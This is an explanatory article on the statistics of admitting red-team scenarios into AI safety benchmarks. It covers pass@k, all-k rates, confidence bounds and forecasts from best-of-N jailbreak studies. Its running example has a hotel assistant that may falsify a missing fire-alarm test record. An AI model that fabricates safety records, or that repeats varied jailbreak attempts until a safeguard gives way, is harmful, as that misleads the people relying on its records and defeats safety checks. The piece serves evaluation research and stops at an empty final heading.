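# How benchmark builders check that a red-team scenario reliably elicits harmful behavior

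## What has to be checked before a scenario can be used as a test

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. For language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, much of this work is done with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests that anyone can run on any model and score in the same way. Current models usually decline a plain request for something harmful, so some safety benchmarks give the model a job and the files and tools to do it, where one way of getting the job done is harmful.

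Builders try out a scenario before adding it to a benchmark. If a model behaves harmfully in one run, it may have done so by chance and might not do it again in the next ninety-nine. It may also be a model that behaves this way for anyone who asks, or the scenario may have elicited the behavior from a model that otherwise declines. The scenario belongs in the benchmark only in the last case, and a single run can't show which explanation is true.

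Suppose a model works as an assistant in a small hotel and has to complete the yearly safety report, but the record of one monthly fire-alarm test is missing. The model can point out the gap or record a test that nobody carried out. The *scenario* is the whole fixed situation, including its instructions, files and tools, and the *target behavior* is making the false entry. An *attempt* is one run of the scenario on one model. A *judge*, which may be a person, a program or a second model, decides from the output whether the target behavior appeared. A *direct request* asks plainly for the same false record, without the hotel setting, and a model that declines gives a *refusal*. Builders try a candidate scenario on the *verification models*, and the *admission rule* is the condition it must meet to enter the benchmark.

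### Why a scenario has a rate

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then samples one, meaning it picks a token at random in proportion to those probabilities. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes temperature as the parameter that controls the randomness of a model's predictions.

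In the hotel scenario, suppose the model has reached the row for the missing month. It gives a probability of 80% to a token that begins "no record found" and 20% to a token that begins a made-up date. At temperature 1, the software uses these probabilities unchanged, so about one attempt in five starts to make up a date. At any other temperature T above zero, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. The split becomes 94 to 6 at T = 0.5 and 67 to 33 at T = 2. At T = 0, the software always takes the likelier token. A real attempt contains hundreds or thousands of such draws, and an early one can change everything after it.

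A scenario may produce the false entry on one attempt and not on another. It therefore has a *per-attempt rate*, p, which is the probability that a single attempt shows the target behavior. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats each attempt as a yes-or-no trial with an unknown probability of success. Its trial includes the judge, whose verdicts can also vary. The rate p therefore describes a particular combination of scenario, model, sampling settings and judge, and may change if any of them changes.

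Setting the temperature to 0 isn't a good way to avoid variation between runs, because the same input can still give different outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why in detail. A provider's server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on traffic. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they go, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the text diverges from there. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites the lab's demonstration, in which 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature 0 gave 80 different completions. With computing routines whose results don't depend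 on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Running the model at temperature 0 to make results perfectly repeatable would still be misleading. In the hotel example, it would reduce the chance of a false entry from 20% to zero, although users running the model at its normal temperature would see the false entry regularly. *GYROval* repeats a similar warning from Miller, who gave the example of a simple true-or-false test in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4 and tripled the variance.

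Many current models no longer let users choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for programmers, lists the setting as deprecated and says that models released after Claude Opus 4.6 accept only the value 1.0. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 rejected a request for temperature 0, so both ran at their providers' defaults. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) counts 33 models that reject or ignore the temperature setting, and 25 that accept no seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws. A single run of a model with a locked temperature cannot show whether the model always behaves that way or only does so occasionally.

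Refusals also vary from one attempt to the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each, across four temperatures and five seeds. A judge model sorted the 70,080 responses into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests did not get the same label all twenty times. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. Even at temperature 0, about 5 to 12% of requests changed label between seeds, though part of that was noise in the judge. The models were fairly small, and labels varied far more for copyright requests than for the rest, so the percentages may not carry over to the largest systems. Still, a model can refuse a direct request on one attempt and comply on another, so one refusal does not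 show that the compliance rate is zero.

### At least once, or every time

Once a scenario has a rate, builders can ask how often the target behavior turns up in a batch of k attempts, and there are two natural ways to put the question. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of the k attempts shows the target behavior. If the attempts are independent, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so

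pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The *all-k rate* is the probability that every one of the k attempts shows it:

all-k rate = p^k

Suppose the model writes the false fire-alarm entry half the time (p = 0.5) and the builders run five attempts. The scenario has a 97% chance of being admitted if they require at least one success (pass@5), but only a 3% chance if they require five (the all-5 rate).

The first of these measures, pass@k, comes from research on code generation. Kulal and colleagues (2019) counted a problem as solved if any of k generated programs passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what a program does. This suits programming because anyone who has the tests can generate a hundred candidates and keep one that works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) adopted the measure to test Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public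 code, on 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

Chen and colleagues print three of the problems along with the model's chance of solving each in one try: 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Those rates make a useful scale, here with the even chance added:

| Per-attempt rate p | pass@5 | all-5 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2.5% | practically 0 |
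| 0.17 | 61% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 99.999% | 59% |

A scenario that elicits the harmful behavior at a rate of 0.17 will usually pass a rule that requires at least one success in five attempts. If the rule requires success in all five, a scenario with a rate of 0.9 will fail about 40% of the time. Even a very low rate can produce a substantial pass@k with enough attempts. For example, a rate of 0.005 gives a pass@k of 39% at k = 100.

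*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) traces the all-k rate to τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents, where it measures whether an agent gets the same task right every time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) apply an all-k rule to red-teaming in *The Great Pretender*. They object that the usual *attack success rate*, the share of harmful goals or attempts that a study counts as successful, can treat a text that works once in ten tries the same as one that works all ten times.

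### Estimating from stored attempts

Nobody knows p. What builders have is a record of n attempts, of which c showed the target behavior. Suppose they ran the hotel scenario five times and saw two false entries, and now want pass@2. The obvious move is to put 2/5 in place of p, which gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, and use instead

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

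where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. Here it is small enough to check by hand. Five attempts make C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs. Three of the attempts had no false entry, and they make C(3, 2) = 3 pairs with no false entry in them. The other seven pairs contain at least one, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.70. Only one pair consists of two false entries, which puts the all-2 rate at C(2, 2) / C(5, 2) = 0.10. The shortcut would have given 0.4² = 0.16.

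The shortcut is biased because it can draw the same stored attempt more than once, and a repeated attempt always has the same result. On average, it therefore overestimates both the chance that all k attempts miss and the chance that all k hit. With a true rate of 0.5 and five stored attempts, it gives an average pass@2 of 0.70 instead of 0.75, and an average all-2 rate of 0.30 instead of 0.25. Storing more attempts reduces the error, and Chen and colleagues used 200 per problem for values of k up to 100.

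An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but any single estimate can be wrong. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, applies the same formula to four runs per task and warns that zero or four failures in four runs do not establish certainty either way. A scenario with a failure probability of p = 0.7 produces four failures in four runs about 24% of the time, and one with p = 0.2 produces none about 41% of the time. Confidence bounds quantify this uncertainty.

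The formula also requires attempts that are separate draws from the same situation. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes a use of the formula in which n was the number of test cases run on a single program. Treating five different scenarios as five attempts at one would be a similar mistake. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found a subtler fault in their own data. They had sent one fixed text a hundred times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so their hundred draws were in effect copies of one attempt. They raised the temperature to 1, reran everything, and now recommend counting the distinct stored responses. This check is easy and worth copying, although short canned refusals will look alike even when the draws are separate.

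### When success means failure

The same formula works on harmful outputs, but a *pass* in a red-team test is a safety failure. The all-k rate therefore measures how reliably the scenario elicits the target behavior, and is a poor measure of how reliably the model avoids it. In τ-bench, a high all-k rate means the agent is reliable. The equivalent for a safe model is the chance of showing no target behavior in k attempts, which is (1 − p)^k, or one minus pass@k. A model with p = 0.1 has an all-5 rate of only 0.001%, but it has a 41% chance of showing the behavior at least once in five attempts.

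An attacker who can retry, like a programmer with unit tests, needs only one success and loses little from failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the difference between a maximum and a mean, since the attacker gets the best of many draws while safety reports give the average. In one of their comparisons, a defense stopped 99.8% of individual draws, but an attacker with a hundred tries still achieved 12 of 100 harmful goals. With a filter that stopped only 95.6% of draws, the attacker achieved 10. The filter's more frequent failures must have been concentrated on the same few goals.

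Averages over a whole set of scenarios hide this kind of clustering. Suppose one set contains two scenarios with success rates of 0.9 and 0 per attempt, and another contains two scenarios with rates of 0.3 each. The first set has a higher average success rate on a single attempt (45% against 30%) but a lower average chance of at least one success in five attempts (50% against 83%). Feng and colleagues observed such a reversal between two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini, where the method that trailed on one attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

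The choice of temperature can also affect whether a scenario passes. Chen and colleagues got their best pass@1 from one model at a temperature of 0.2 and their best pass@100 at 0.8, because more varied programs give more chances that one of them works. A builder who picks the temperature after looking at the results could similarly get a weak scenario past a rule that requires only one success. But a higher temperature doesn't always elicit more harmful behavior. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1.0, perhaps because the text had become less coherent.

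The largest change is in what a success proves. A program that passes good unit tests shows that the model can solve the problem, and no baseline is needed. To interpret a false fire-alarm record, we also need to know what the model would have done without the hotel scenario. Suppose that p is 0.5 in the hotel scenario and 0.4 for the direct request. Then pass@5 is 97% for the first and 92% for the second, so the scenario adds very little. If p for the direct request is instead 0.02, its pass@5 is about 10%, and the scenario makes a large difference. Five attempts in the hotel scenario alone can't distinguish these two cases. Most harmful behavior also has no unit test, so benchmark builders have to rely on a judge, who can be wrong.

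Builders and their critics disagree about what has to be checked before a scenario is admitted as a test. Some accept a scenario that elicits the target behavior once in several attempts, because attackers and busy deployments get many tries. Others require the behavior on most attempts, so that people who later run the scenario a few times can expect to see it again. Others think successes in the scenario mean little unless they are compared with the results of direct requests to the same model, because only that comparison shows what the scenario adds. Still others want builders to settle exactly what they are counting, and whether their judge can recognize it, before they address any of these questions.

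## The view that one success in several attempts is enough

Some builders admit a scenario if it produces the target behavior at least once in, say, five attempts. They argue that even rare behavior is likely to occur when many people use a model. In the hotel example, suppose the model makes the false fire-alarm entry in one attempt out of a thousand. If 3,000 hotels use the same assistant and each has a month missing from its record, the chance of at least one false entry is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%, and the expected number is three. A single attacker can get the same odds by trying 3,000 times.

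Some safety requirements are also absolute. If a developer's rule is that the model must never falsify a safety record, one genuine instance breaks it, however rare such instances are. More attempts would only help the developer estimate how often this happens.

A stricter admission rule also tends to exclude rare failures, which ordinary testing is most likely to miss. A scenario that elicits harmful behavior in 10% of attempts, for example, has almost no chance of passing a rule that requires five successes in five attempts. But in a product with millions of users, a failure that occurs in 10% of attempts is very frequent.

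### How success grows with retries

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known measurements of the effect of retrying. The team sent a model up to 10,000 randomly varied versions of each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public red-teaming benchmark, stopping when one succeeded. Researchers call this best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of attempts. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered attempt succeeded for 0.6% of the requests, 100 varied attempts for 41%, and 10,000 for 78%. The team checked by hand every output that its automatic judge had flagged.

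Those models are now two years old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The shape of the curve has had more influence. Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each model. This is a power law, which makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. They fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the final success rate, after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points, and the forecasts were too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates.

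The successes were often hard to repeat. When Hughes and colleagues reran the successful texts 100 times each at temperature 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful response 46% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 15%. This is partly a selection effect, since a search that stops at the first success will often stop on a text that worked by chance. The low repeat rate is a problem for a benchmark builder who keeps the successful text as a test, though not for an attacker who already has the answer.

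### Many users, one attempt each

In a deployment, the attempts come from many people with different requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mainly from Anthropic, study this case. They give each query its own per-attempt rate, which they call its elicitation probability. If n queries have rates p₁ to pₙ and each gets one attempt, the chance that at least one shows the target behavior is

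aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A thousand different queries that each elicit the behavior at a rate of 0.001 give an aggregate risk of 63%, though none of them elicits it reliably. Jones and colleagues found in their own data that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high rate.

A developer may test a thousand queries before release, while the deployed model receives billions. The query with the highest rate of harmful behavior in deployment is probably not in the test set, so the developer has to forecast its rate. Jones and colleagues first find the rate of every test query. In most of their experiments, they calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of one particular harmful answer, which lets them measure very small rates without millions of runs. They convert each rate p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten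 highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect these points to fall roughly on a straight line. With 900 test queries, the highest score corresponds to a share of 1 in 900. Extending the line to 1 in 90,000 gives a forecast for the worst query in a deployment a hundred times larger than the test set.

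For that hundredfold step, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer whose small test produced no failures would otherwise have no estimate.

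The method also worked on ordinary use without an attacker. The team generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in areas such as sales and medicine, and asked one model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, although Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work. A forecast from only ten values depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test set. It also holds only if later queries resemble the tested ones, and they may not, because attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it.

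These results support including rare failures in a benchmark. They also show that builders who admit scenarios after one success should keep the full record of attempts, because forecasting requires the rate at which each scenario elicits the behavior, and a note that the behavior appeared "at least once" doesn't give that rate.

### Why one average rate misleads

Calculating pass@k from a single success rate pooled across all the attempts in a benchmark can overstate the result. Suppose half the scenarios never produce the target behavior (p = 0) and the other half produce it on one attempt in five (p = 0.2). The pooled rate is 0.1, which gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The true average is 34%, because the first half never succeed and the second half succeed within five attempts 67% of the time. The error grows with more attempts. At k = 100, the pooled rate gives a pass@k of nearly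 100%, while the true figure can't exceed 50%.

The 41% figure would be correct if each of the five attempts used a new scenario picked at random, which is closer to a deployment in which many people make one attempt each. The 34% figure applies to an attacker who keeps trying to reach a single goal.

Success rates vary widely across the requests in real benchmarks, and many are often close to zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this to explain a puzzle in the best-of-N results. For a single request with success rate p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. With p = 0.2, it is about 0.001% after 50 attempts. Yet Hughes and colleagues' curves, which were averaged over all requests, improved much more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found the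 exponential fall on each individual request. Requests with high rates succeed early, and after that the average depends on the few with very low rates.

They also proved that, under mild mathematical conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the number of requests with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) for p close to zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception whose curve improved faster than a power law. This fits the account, because every request had succeeded on it within the allowed attempts, so there was no group with extremely low success rates.

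### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues based a forecasting method on the spread of success rates across queries. They first make 100 attempts on each of the 159 HarmBench queries and count the successes for each.

They then estimate how the true rates vary across the queries using a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. A smaller α puts more of the queries near zero. They choose the α and β that make the 159 observed counts most likely. The calculation allows for chance in each count, so a query with no successes in 100 attempts can still have a true rate above zero.

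If the rates follow a beta distribution, the share of queries with no success after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α) when N is large. The forecast therefore starts from the success rate already observed after n attempts, written ASR@n, and reduces the remaining share:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Here n is 100 and N is 1,000.

Feng and colleagues compare this with a naive formula that puts each query's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^1000 and averages the results. A query with one success in 100 attempts gets a forecast of 99.996%, and a query with none gets zero. The naive forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore almost the same as the share of queries that had already succeeded after 100. For example, a query with a true success rate of 0.005 has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. But it also has a 61% chance of failing all of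 the first 100, in which case the formula gives it a forecast of zero.

In one of their tests on GPT-4.1-mini, the naive forecast was 77.2%, so about 22.8% of the queries had no success after 100 attempts. The published forecast for 1,000 attempts was 89.4%, which corresponds to an α of about one third. With that α, ten times as many attempts multiply the share of queries without a success by 0.1^(1/3), or 0.46, reducing it to 10.6%. The actual result was 92.6%.

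Over twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive formula. The naive forecast was too low in every combination except one, where both forecasts and the true value were 100%. Pooling has the opposite error, but both errors occur because pass@k climbs steeply at first as p rises and then flattens. Averaging the rates before applying the formula therefore gives too high a result, while applying it to noisy estimates of each rate gives too low a result.

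The method can also work with far fewer attempts. In one test with 10 attempts per query, it predicted a success rate of 93.05% after 50 attempts, close to the actual 93.30%, while the naive formula predicted 70.57%. But the fit relies on many queries. When Feng and colleagues used 40 queries instead of 159, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. A builder with five attempts on one scenario has no spread of rates to fit, and a forecast for the whole set would not give that scenario's rate.

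Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also recommend fitting the spread of rates. They say that drawing a line through the early part of a pass@k curve works badly with few samples because all the points come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. Some of the fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%. They also suggest giving extra attempts to the items with the fewest successes, because a forecast for 1,000 attempts depends heavily on whether a rate is 0.001 or 0.0001 but hardly changes if it is 0.25 or 0.75.

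Researchers still dispute how far such forecasts can reach. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran 10,000 attempts on each of 400 harmful requests with two small open models. The exponent of the supposed power law kept rising with the number of attempts. According to Biroli, extremely low success rates are rarer than a beta distribution implies. Biroli also extrapolated from 100 attempts to 10,000 to predict the share of requests still without a success. The beta method of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other, while Biroli's own model was off by about 1.2 on both. These results don't undermine the tenfold forecasts of Feng and colleagues, but they give a reason to distrust the same formula over a hundredfold range.

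### Attempts that are copies of each other

Every calculation so far multiplies the chances of failure on each attempt, which is valid only if the attempts are independent. Suppose p is 0.2, but a software fault makes the other four attempts repeat the first. The chance of at least one success then falls from 67% to 20%. The chance of five successes rises from 0.03% to 20%, so the fault could also make a weak scenario look reliable.

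Zhang and colleagues, whose hundred attempts had turned out to be copies of one, point out that attempts can differ only if the input changes or if the model or its defenses choose some of their output at random. Neither happened in their early runs, where the responses differed only through small numerical effects in the server. Each response looked normal when read alone. The per-attempt rates were still usable as results for a single try, but the at-least-once figures did not describe an attacker who retries.

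When a builder reruns an unchanged scenario, the results vary only through the model's sampling, but an attacker can also change the text. With 500 varied attempts per request, Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 56% of requests with GPT-4o, 22 times the rate for 500 unaltered repeats. At temperature 0, unaltered repeats added almost nothing. Five reruns of a fixed scenario may therefore underestimate what a persistent attacker can do. The formulas also leave out attackers who learn from each failure, because they use a fixed success rate for every attempt, as Kazdan and colleagues state.

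### What one success can't tell a builder

One success in five attempts is good evidence that the behavior can happen, provided the judge was right. False alarms add up over attempts just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, a model that never misbehaves has a 10% chance of at least one flag in five attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. In a blind check on one model, Biroli found that only 14% of the responses flagged by one automatic judge were harmful, compared with 79% for another. Under an at-least-once rule, a person should read the successful output before benchmark builders admit the scenario.

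The more serious weakness is that at-least-once scores soon reach a ceiling. This makes models hard to compare, though benchmarks exist largely to show which ones are safer. Zhang and colleagues tested two attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. Within a hundred attempts, the attacks achieved 95 and 89 of 100 harmful goals, so they look almost equal, but on a single attempt they succeeded 50% and 11% of the time. A defense that cut the first attack's per-attempt success from 50% to 33% reduced the number of goals achieved only from 95 to 93. The defense does little against someone who can try a hundred times, but it matters to a user who tries once. Some critics object that retrying changes the quantity being measured.

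Builders could avoid the ceiling by using the at-least-once rule only to admit scenarios, then scoring models on single attempts. But the rule would still let in many weak scenarios. Suppose a builder has 100 candidates, of which 80 have a per-attempt success rate of 0.05 on the verification model and 20 have a rate of 0.5. A weak candidate has a 23% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and a strong one has a 97% chance. On average, the builder will admit about 18 weak scenarios and 19 strong ones. Nearly half of the benchmark will consist of scenarios that produce the target behavior about once in twenty attempts, even on the model used to select them.

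Suppose a safer model shows the behavior one fifth as often as another model in every scenario. In a strong scenario, where the rates are 0.5 and 0.1, about 20 attempts per model give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In a weak scenario, where the rates are 0.05 and 0.01, the same chance requires about 280 attempts per model. A large benchmark can combine results from many weak scenarios, but each one contributes little. With five attempts per model, there is about a 74% chance that neither model shows the behavior in a weak scenario.

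## The view that a scenario must work on most attempts

Requiring more successes keeps most weak scenarios out. Suppose the same 100 candidates, 80 with a per-attempt success rate of 0.05 and 20 with a rate of 0.5, must elicit the target behavior in at least three of five attempts. On average, ten strong scenarios and only about 0.1 weak ones pass. The other ten strong scenarios fail by chance. Supporters of a consistency requirement accept that loss because they think a scenario that rarely works is a poor measuring instrument.

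One problem with scenarios that rarely work is that their results are hard to replicate. Suppose two teams each run the hotel scenario five times on a model that makes the false entry in one attempt out of ten. Each team has a 59% chance of seeing no false entry, so there is a 48% chance that one team reports the behavior and the other doesn't, even if neither makes a mistake. At a rate of 0.9, both teams would almost certainly see it at least once.

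A weak scenario is also a poor test of whether a fix worked. Suppose a developer retrains the model and runs the scenario again. If the old rate was 0.9, two attempts without a false entry are enough to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the rate is unchanged. If the old rate was 0.1, the developer needs 29 attempts without a false entry.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of evidence from a test result by comparing how likely that result is from a safe model and from an unsafe one. If a test elicits harm from the unsafe model 90% of the time and from the safe one 10% of the time, the safe model is nine times as likely to produce a clean attempt. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes about 4,400 clean attempts to reach the same ratio. This is partly because the second pair of rates is proportionally closer together, but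 even if the unsafe model's 0.1% rate were nine times the safe model's, it would take about 2,500.

Kaur's argument also implies that a highly reliable scenario can be nearly useless for telling models apart if it works on almost all of them. If a scenario elicits harm from the unsafe model 90% of the time and from the safe one 85% of the time, five clean attempts are weaker evidence than the single clean attempt above.

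Developers can look for changes in consistency across a whole set of scenarios. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never completes, and compares two versions of an agent with McNemar's test. This test ignores tasks that stay in the same class. If a change to the agent made no difference, the tasks that switched should be equally likely to switch in either direction. For example, after a fix, nine scenarios that used to elicit the target behavior every time might no longer do so, while one scenario starts to elicit it every time. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

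### Counting only unbroken success

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the all-k rate in tests where agents dealt with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its all-8 rate was about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of completing each task on every attempt, the all-8 rate would have been about 2%. The real figure was higher because GPT-4o completed some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

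Agents in 2026 still show a large gap between completing a task once and completing it every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results from twenty attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, the most of any model, but its all-20 rate, the estimated share of tasks completed on all twenty attempts, was 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the best all-20 rate, at 47.5%. These estimates come from raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which overstates the all-20 rate. This method gives 11.8% for GPT-5.2, but the model completed only 44 tasks, or 8.7%, on all twenty attempts. It never completed 77 tasks, and it completed the remaining three quarters on only some attempts.

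In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis and colleagues count an attack text as successful only if the judge returns a harmful verdict all k times. The expected success rate for a set of queries is the average of p^k, where p is each query's chance of a harmful verdict on a single attempt. If half the queries have p = 1 and the other half have p = 0.5, the expected rate is 75% at k = 1, 52% at k = 5 and 50% at k = 10. As k grows, the rate approaches the share of queries that never fail.

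The team ran four published attack methods on five open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations of method, model and judge they tried. The success rate of PAIR, the most successful method, fell from 96% to 80%, though the ranking of the methods stayed the same. When the team kept only texts that had passed ten times in a row, instead of once, the success rate under the ten-verdict rule rose by 12 to 30 points.

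These results support the consistency view less than they seem to. With the judge at temperature 0, the success rate was the same after ten verdicts as after one, so the whole fall came from variation in the judge's verdicts, not in the models' behavior. The fall shows that one verdict from a randomly varying judge is unreliable, but it gives little evidence of how often a model repeats a harmful action. The precision of the percentages is also unclear, because the paper gives the size of the test set as 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

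### A rate for each scenario

Requiring all five attempts to succeed discards information, because a scenario that worked four times gets the same result as one that never worked. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, propose rerunning each attack several times and calculating its individual success rate. They ran 384 attacks 50 times each on GPT-4o at temperature 1. The success rates formed one peak near zero and another group at higher values.

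Sorting such a collection by single attempts is unreliable, because an attack with a success rate of 0.1 will occasionally succeed and look strong, while one with a rate of 0.7 will look like a failure 30% of the time. Freenor and colleagues later used examples of strong and weak attacks to improve the program that wrote them. The program improved more when they chose the examples by their success rates over 50 runs than by single attempts.

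Freenor and colleagues tested one model, which also wrote the attacks and judged the results, so other models may show a different spread. They chose 50 repetitions mainly to save computing time, and found that more repetitions hardly changed the estimates. Even so, an attack that succeeds in 25 of 50 attempts could easily have a true success rate anywhere between 37% and 63%.

Builders can also use individual rates to find faulty tests. Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked those with zero or low success, in case the instructions were ambiguous. Builders of red-team scenarios have the same reason to check low rates. If the hotel assistant almost never makes a false entry, it may be honest, or it may never have opened the file with the missing month.

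### How much five attempts can show

Suppose the hotel scenario produces a false entry in five attempts out of five. The measured rate is 100%, but a scenario with a true rate of p = 0.55 would also do this about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05), and one with a lower rate would do it less often. The result therefore supports only the claim that p is above about 55%. This is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound, which equals 0.05^(1/n) for n successes in n attempts.

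For records with some failures, the bound is the rate at which a result at least that good would occur 5% of the time:

| Successes in five attempts | One-sided 95% lower bound on p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 5 | 55% |

A rule that admits scenarios after three successes in five attempts will keep out most of the very weak ones, but passing it doesn't show that a particular scenario works on most attempts. Five attempts can show that only if all five succeed.

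Stronger claims need many more attempts. Showing that p is above 90% takes 29 successes in a row, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. Many good scenarios would fail this test, since even one with a true rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of succeeding 29 times in a row. Builders can allow for one failure by planning 46 attempts from the start, but they can't extend a 29-attempt test after seeing a failure, because the extra chance to pass would weaken the guarantee.

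The standard formula for a margin of error is unreliable with so few attempts. It gives a range of r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the measured rate and n is the number of attempts. After five successes in five attempts, r is 1 and the margin is zero, as if the builder had proved that the scenario never fails. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the stored results, has the same problem because every resample of five successes contains only successes.

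The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains the true rates that would make the observed result unsurprising, and its limits are

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on yes-or-no results. With 15 samples, nominal 95% intervals from the basic bootstrap contained the true value only 69% of the time, against 96% for Wilson's. At 100 samples the figures were 91% and 95%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) likewise found that the usual approximation fails on small samples, while Wilson intervals and Bayesian ones hold up.

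### Why admitted scenarios do worse when rerun

All of these bounds assume that the builder didn't use the same results to choose the scenario. Admission rules break this assumption. Of the 20 strong candidates with a true rate of 0.5, about ten will succeed in at least three of five attempts. Their average measured rate will be 69%, because the rule has removed every record below 60%. If the builder reruns those ten, the average will fall back to about 50%, although the scenarios haven't changed.

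The effect is larger under the at-least-once rule. The about 18 weak scenarios it admits will average a measured rate of 22% in their admission attempts, against a true rate of 5%.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, defines it as the gap between a selected option's estimated result and its true average. The gap was large in the reruns by Hughes and colleagues. Across all their models, texts that had just succeeded produced harmful responses only 30% of the time on average at temperature 1. The figure was 25% for images and 15% for audio.

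Builders can correct this selection effect by running each scenario again after admitting it and using only the new attempts to estimate how often it elicits harmful behavior. The new attempts played no part in the selection, so their average is unbiased. If builders revise a scenario between attempts, the new attempts must use the finished version. If they then drop the scenarios that did badly in the second round, the selection effect returns, and the remaining scenarios need a third round.

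Retesting only the candidates that pass a first screen saves runs. Five attempts on each of 100 candidates take 500 runs, and 20 fresh attempts on each of the ten that pass take another 200, for a total of 700. Giving every candidate 25 attempts from the start would take 2,500.

### Repeated runs at temperature 0

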